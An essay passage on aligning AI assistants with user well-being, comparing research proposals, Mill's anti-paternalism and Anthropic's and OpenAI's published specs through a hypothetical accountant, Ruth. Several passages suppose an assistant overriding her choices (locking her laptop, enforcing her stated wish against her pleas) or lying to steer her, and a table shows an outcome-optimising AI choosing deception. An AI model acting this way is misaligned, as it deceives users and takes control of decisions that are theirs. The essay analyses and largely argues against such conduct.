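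Psychologists spent most of the twentieth century studying mental illness before they paid similar attention to what makes a life go well. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI researchers should broaden their work in the same way. They want AI that supports human flourishing as well as staying safe. Unlike Yudkowsky, they don't look for one coherent answer by extrapolating what people would wish.

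Ashton Anderson and colleagues make a more limited proposal in *Position*. Companies would keep training chatbots for immediate approval where that works well, as in coding or summarising, but would also offer at least one mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether to turn it on.

| | Laukkonen and colleagues | Anderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Mood, loneliness and satisfaction, along with growth in autonomy, skill and resilience | Established well-being questionnaires, along with outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals |
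| Time horizon | Long studies, supplemented by early signs that predict later flourishing | Follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation, with users who agree to them |
| Role of the assistant | An expert adviser, like a doctor or lawyer, whose client makes the final choice | Whichever the user picks: a concierge who does the task, a collaborator who thinks it through with her, or a coach who challenges her |

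Both groups avoid committing themselves to a theory of well-being. Laukkonen and colleagues treat pleasure, satisfied desires, objective goods and virtue as parts of flourishing that support one another. That is reasonable as long as the parts rise and fall together, but Ruth's may not. One questionnaire that Anderson and colleagues recommend, the PERMA Profiler, asks about positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, with separate questions on health. Suppose Ruth gets her wish, and her scores out of ten change over a year like this:

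| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | 6 | 6 |
| Engagement | 5 | 8 |
| Relationships | 7 | 4 |
| Meaning | 5 | 7 |
| Accomplishment | 5 | 9 |
| Health | 5 | 3 |

If designers leave out health, Ruth's average rises from 5.6 to 6.8. If they include it and count health and relationships three times as heavily as the rest, her average falls from 5.7 to 5.1. Her answers are the same in both calculations, so the designers' choice of weights determines whether the assistant counts as having done her good.

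The time horizon matters as much. Developers learn more from a follow-up after three weeks than from a rating at the end of a chat, but Ruth might be at her most enthusiastic then, and high blood pressure can take decades to damage a heart. Because later outcomes are slow to collect, Anderson and colleagues suggest faster substitutes, such as scoring single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, or training a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. They acknowledge that someone still has to specify the long-term goal beforehand.

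Laukkonen and colleagues also look for early signs of flourishing, such as a stronger sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others, or a shift from impulsive, first-order desires to reflective, second-order ones. By the second sign, Ruth would be doing well as soon as she lost interest in cooking videos and began to act on her wish never to rest. They also suggest that an assistant could remember which of a user's preferences are first-order and which are second-order, and put her reflective values ahead of her impulsive requests. If Ruth begged for a night off in the third week, an assistant designed to promote her well-being might dismiss this as an impulse and enforce her wish never to rest, even though that wish threatens her well-being.

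The opt-in mode does better here, because a coach could challenge Ruth's considered wish as well as her impulses. Anderson and colleagues want the coach to briefly justify any pushback with the user's stated goals or with evidence, and they would let the user overrule it. Ruth's stated goal is to stop resting, so the coach would have to rely on evidence or on other things she cares about. It could point out that tired people make more mistakes with figures, or ask how she expects to stay close to her children. In this mode, the coach would also consider harm to others, including the children's loss of their mother's company.

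Such a mode would also watch for problems that build up over many conversations, including disrupted sleep. It might slow the conversation down, mention the pattern or, in serious cases, suggest outside help. This could be very useful to someone who had slipped into working late without noticing, but Ruth already knows about the pattern and has asked for more of it.

Both proposals rely heavily on the user's consent. Laukkonen and colleagues contrast "consented guidance", in which people authorise an AI to align their actions with their higher-order goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. Ruth has asked for consented guidance. Laukkonen and colleagues also ask what an AI should do when its assessment of a person's flourishing differs greatly from what that person says they want, but they leave the answer to future research.

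### The norms of a good assistant

Tan and colleagues think that even informed preferences can guide an AI only part of the way. Their argument, applied to Ruth, runs roughly as follows:

1. Sometimes people's preferences change because they learn something. If Ruth discovers that she makes expensive mistakes after midnight and stops wanting to work then, her new preference is better informed than her old one, and an AI can aim at it.
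2. But preferences also change through drift, through deliberate effort, through experiences that transform people, and through adaptation to harsh or addictive surroundings. Ruth could know the same facts before and after she stopped caring about rest.
3. In such cases, neither the old preferences nor the new ones are more informed or more rational.
4. So telling an AI to satisfy her informed preferences doesn't tell it which ones to satisfy. Serving whatever she currently prefers, or averaging her preferences over time, brings back the problems that arose with the video app.

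A defender of Railton can say the AI should aim for what a fully informed version of the present Ruth would want her to become. That gives an answer, but it lets her present self judge her later self, and the same rule would have kept the music student from ever enjoying a symphony. An objectivist can say one of Ruth's two selves is simply better off. The argument shows that information alone doesn't settle such cases, though it leaves open that something else could.

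Tan and colleagues would instead align each AI with the standards of its role. They point out that developers already do something like this. Raters comparing a chatbot's answers mostly judge how helpful, truthful or harmless each one is, not which would suit their own lives, so their ratings are evidence about what makes a good assistant. Developers could say so openly and ask everyone with a stake to help decide the standards.

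They suggest what those standards might include. A good assistant admits that it may not know what someone values, and doesn't assume that a preference she has in one setting holds in all others. When a choice has no clearly best answer, it helps her understand her options without pretending to know which is best. It respects other people as well as her own values, which may take priority over what she asks for in the moment, and it lets those values develop without manipulating her.

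An assistant that met these standards would start by asking Ruth why she wants to stop resting. Tan and colleagues argue that preferences are built from reasons and values, so her answer matters more than the strength of her wish. If she wants to provide for her children, the assistant could help her ask for a raise or look for a better-paid job. If she is afraid of disappointing her colleagues, it could help her work out what they actually expect of her. But she might answer that a life of constant work is a fine one. Respect for her values would then be a reason to help her, and concern for her children would be a reason to hesitate. The standards include no rule for weighing these reasons.

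One advantage of this approach is that people already know a lot about roles. Most of us can tell a good secretary from a bad one without a theory of well-being. We expect a good secretary to book the late meeting and perhaps mention that it's the fourth this week. But different roles assume different ideas of what is good for people. A sports coach may rightly urge someone through exhaustion, while a nurse should usually tell the same person to lie down. To say how Ruth's assistant should behave, we first have to decide which role it most resembles, and that depends partly on what we think is good for her.

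The people who agree on the standards may also have bad values. Kazeev and Phan raise this objection to Tan's proposal, arguing that a negotiation among such people can end up endorsing what they already believe. If the partners at Ruth's firm decided what counts as a good assistant, the assistant would probably keep her at her desk. Tan and colleagues partly answer this, since they would sometimes give extra weight to the people a system could harm most, which here might mean consulting accountants who had burnt out. But someone has to count burnout as a harm before those accountants get extra weight.

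### Fixed limits on serving wants

Kazeev and Phan would let AI serve a wide range of human wants, provided it meets four minimum standards that no preference can override: competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, is the objective. The other three constrain how the AI may solve it, and if every useful answer would break one of them, the AI should refuse.

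These minimum standards were chosen because people can check each of them against something other than approval. They can judge accuracy by the facts, honesty by whether the AI's statements match what it internally represents as true, competence by results, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably and to everyone. The standards leave many real disagreements open, such as whether to put family or independence first, and on those the AI should adapt to the people it serves.

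Kazeev and Phan also use the floor to criticise coherent extrapolated volition. An AI following it would still take what people would want as its final standard, however carefully it idealised their wishes. If it concluded that idealised people would approve of some kindly meant lies, it would tell those lies, which the floor would forbid regardless of what anyone would want. Kazeev and Phan add that an AI would need accuracy and competence just to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, so extrapolation already depends on half of the floor.

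This is a fair criticism of extrapolation without limits, though Yudkowsky could add a rule against lying to his proposal. Kazeev and Phan's defence of honesty is weaker. They argue that accuracy, honesty and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal, but this doesn't explain why an AI should be honest in the rare case where a lie would serve everyone's goals better. A stronger defence might be that people can't rely on an assistant they know will lie whenever it thinks a lie would help.

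Their warning about such lies matters especially to anyone who wants to optimise for well-being. They cite research suggesting that people stay motivated partly by overestimating their own abilities and prospects. An AI rewarded only for good outcomes would learn this, and might exaggerate a treatment's benefits so that patients kept taking it, or hide facts from someone to make her give up a hopeless business. Kazeev and Phan see such lies as the opposite of flattery, which deceives people to win their approval rather than to improve their lives.

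For this reason, they think honesty has to be a constraint rather than one more thing to weigh. Suppose accurate claims about sleep would have a 20% chance of persuading Ruth to rest, exaggerated claims would have a 60% chance, and resting is worth 10 points to her.

| How designers treat lying | Expected value of the truth | Expected value of the lie | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only outcomes count | 2 | 6 | Lies |
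| Lying costs 3 points | 2 | 3 | Lies |
| Lying costs 5 points | 2 | 1 | Tells the truth |
| Lying costs 5 points, but resting is worth 20 | 4 | 7 | Lies |
| The AI may not lie | 2 | Not an option | Tells the truth |

If the AI faces a fixed penalty for lying, however large, it will still lie when enough is at stake. A constraint against lying prevents this, and still lets the AI choose what to emphasise and when to bring it up, as an honest doctor can.

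The floor would stop the assistant from telling Ruth that five hours' sleep is plenty or frightening her with invented risks, but not from helping her. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines which results count as success, and that people may legitimately differ in choosing between contested goals. The assistant could therefore give Ruth an accurate, honest, lawful and very effective plan for giving up rest. Their proposal appeals to people's aspirations for what AI should be like, but it doesn't evaluate Ruth's aspirations for herself.

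Critics may say that the floor reflects the values of the Western Enlightenment. Kazeev and Phan grant that their defence of it belongs to a tradition, but reply that its standards are based on something other than a population's preferences. This reply works well for accuracy but less well for competence, because we can't tell from the results whether the assistant succeeded until someone decides whether to count Ruth's billable hours or her years of good health.

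### The case against paternalism

An assistant that tried to talk Ruth out of her plan, or refused to help with it, could be wrong about what is good for her. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it probably does so wrongly and in the wrong place. Ruth's assistant has only the information she gives it and what it can observe, which may not include her plan to retire at fifty or the fact that work is what keeps her going after her father's death.

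We can estimate how confident the assistant would have to be. Let *p* be the probability that Ruth's want is bad for her. Let *b* be the benefit of stopping her if it is, *c* the harm of stopping her if it isn't, and *k* the cost to her of losing control over her own decision either way. Interfering does more good than harm only if

$$p\,b - (1-p)\,c - k > 0 \quad \text{or, equivalently,} \quad p > \frac{c+k}{b+c}$$

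| What the assistant does | *b* | *c* | *k* | How sure it must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks her laptop at eleven | 10 | 10 | 4 | More than 70% |
| Warns her and explains why | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than 25% |
| Acts to prevent a likely death | 40 | 10 | 4 | More than 28% |

The warning has a smaller benefit because Ruth may ignore it, but it does her very little harm if the assistant is wrong, so honest advice is much easier to justify than control. The numbers are invented, but the last row helps to explain why many people would accept more interference in a case of severe anorexia than in Ruth's. An AI company has an extra reason to set a high bar for interfering. A friend who misjudges Ruth harms one person, while an assistant that interferes with a million people and is wrong about a tenth of them harms a hundred thousand.

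People also disagree about well-being even when they know the same facts. Laukkonen and colleagues note that Aristotle tied flourishing to virtuous activity, Confucian thinkers emphasised harmony and obligations to others, and Buddhist thinkers sought freedom from craving. One tradition might see a life without rest as devotion, and another might see it as craving. An objectivist can reply that disagreement doesn't show that nobody is right, and that most views count exhaustion and loneliness as bad. But there is still something disrespectful about an assistant that settles the dispute for Ruth and runs her life accordingly.

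It may matter that people choose for themselves, whatever they choose. If autonomy is part of well-being, forcing Ruth to rest might add 5 points to her well-being through better health but subtract 6 through lost autonomy. Others think she has a right to make her own decisions even when they make her life worse. On this view, her right would count against locking her laptop even if the assistant knew everything about what was good for her.

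The most worrying objection is about power. A company that chooses which definition of flourishing its assistant follows also chooses it, to some extent, for everyone who uses the assistant. Laukkonen and colleagues note that Chinese law requires generative AI to align with the Communist Party's core socialist values, and they think any central attempt to define the good life will become paternalistic or authoritarian. On a smaller scale, if Ruth's firm supplied her assistant, the firm could measure her accomplishments and treat the result as her well-being.

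Like Leibo and colleagues, Laukkonen and colleagues would spread this power among many groups. Professional bodies, charities and local communities could each design settings for users to choose from. But Ruth admires people who never rest, so she might well choose settings they designed.

### Consent, explanation and override

Defenders of well-being as a target can reply that guidance isn't paternalistic if the person has asked for it. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin discussed this idea in a 1972 essay, using the example of Odysseus, who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he asked for release. Similarly, if Ruth turns on a coaching mode on Sunday, she has given the assistant permission to challenge her on Tuesday night.

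Consent has two limits as a safeguard. People who need to hear an objection may never turn on a mode in which the assistant objects. People can also consent to being helped with wants that are bad for them. Ruth could ask the assistant to keep her at her desk and to ignore her if she later begged to go to bed. Odysseus gave the same kind of order, but we approve of his because the Sirens would have killed him. Anderson and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by letting users leave a mode at any time, so an exhausted Ruth could change her mind.

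Explanation helps because it lets people correct the assistant. If the assistant tells Ruth it is worried about her children, she can reply that they are spending the summer with their grandparents. Mill made a related point about a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, someone may seize him, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But once he understands the danger, he should usually decide for himself. By this standard, the assistant should make sure Ruth understands the risks, but it would not be justified in stopping her afterwards.

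Ruth's ability to override the assistant limits the damage it can do when it is wrong about her, but it also means that she can override good advice every night until her health fails. A defender can accept this, because what is good for Ruth and what an AI should act on are separate questions. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people who are free to opt out, and say that these should be audited too. For instance, more people might choose a "coach" if the alternative were called a "servant" than if it were called a "concierge".

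Declining to help someone is also different from stopping her. A friend who won't help you give up sleep hasn't taken away any of your freedom. This seems right as long as Ruth can easily get help elsewhere or make the plan herself. The argument would be less convincing if nearly everyone depended on a few assistants that all followed the same rules, because their refusal would be more like a ban.

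### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

AI companies have had to take positions on these questions. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith describe the character and values the company wants Claude to have. (Carlsmith is the philosopher who raised the problems of indeterminacy, circularity and passivity.) They write that Claude should consider what a user is asking for and why, respect her right to make decisions about her own life, and give weight to her long-term flourishing, all "without being paternalistic or dishonest". They don't equate helping her with following her instructions or pleasing her.

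Askell and Carlsmith use endorsement on reflection mainly to decide when people may rely on Claude. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, and this is fine because she would endorse relying on Claude on reflection. But they also want Claude to be wary when it can reasonably infer that relying on it isn't in someone's interest. These two tests usually give the same result, but if Ruth relied on Claude to keep her working through the night, she would endorse this on reflection even though it would probably be bad for her.

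Claude's constitution directs it to draw on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life, so that it doesn't impose its own idea of the good. People generally regard flattery and "enabling unhealthy patterns" as harmful, and moralising as disrespectful. Helping someone plan to give up rest might enable an unhealthy pattern, while lecturing them about it would be moralising. Claude would have to judge which danger was greater, and it could not exaggerate the risks to dissuade the person, because the constitution rules out even white lies.

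OpenAI emphasises autonomy more. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* describes the assistant as a tool for empowering users and developers, with the aim of maximising users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. It also contains rules for limiting harm, and defaults that users and developers can change. When OpenAI announced an earlier version that February, it wrote that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, a December 2025 update directed models to love humanity and be warm.

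OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the company's reasons. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. They should follow a chain of command, made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. This limits how much a model can act on its own view of what is good for Ruth. It doesn't put Ruth fully in charge, because developers rank above users. If her firm built the assistant, the firm's instructions would usually take priority over hers.

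OpenAI's approach is safer if a model misjudges what is good for people, and Anthropic's if people misjudge it themselves. The difference might hardly show for most of a conversation with Ruth, because an assistant built on either approach could tell her the truth about sleep, ask what she hopes to gain and help her finish the accounts sooner. If she still wanted a plan for giving up rest, OpenAI's emphasis on autonomy would favour writing it, unless one of its rules about harm applied. Anthropic's constitution could support either writing the plan with a frank warning or openly declining, depending on how badly Claude thought the plan would turn out for her.
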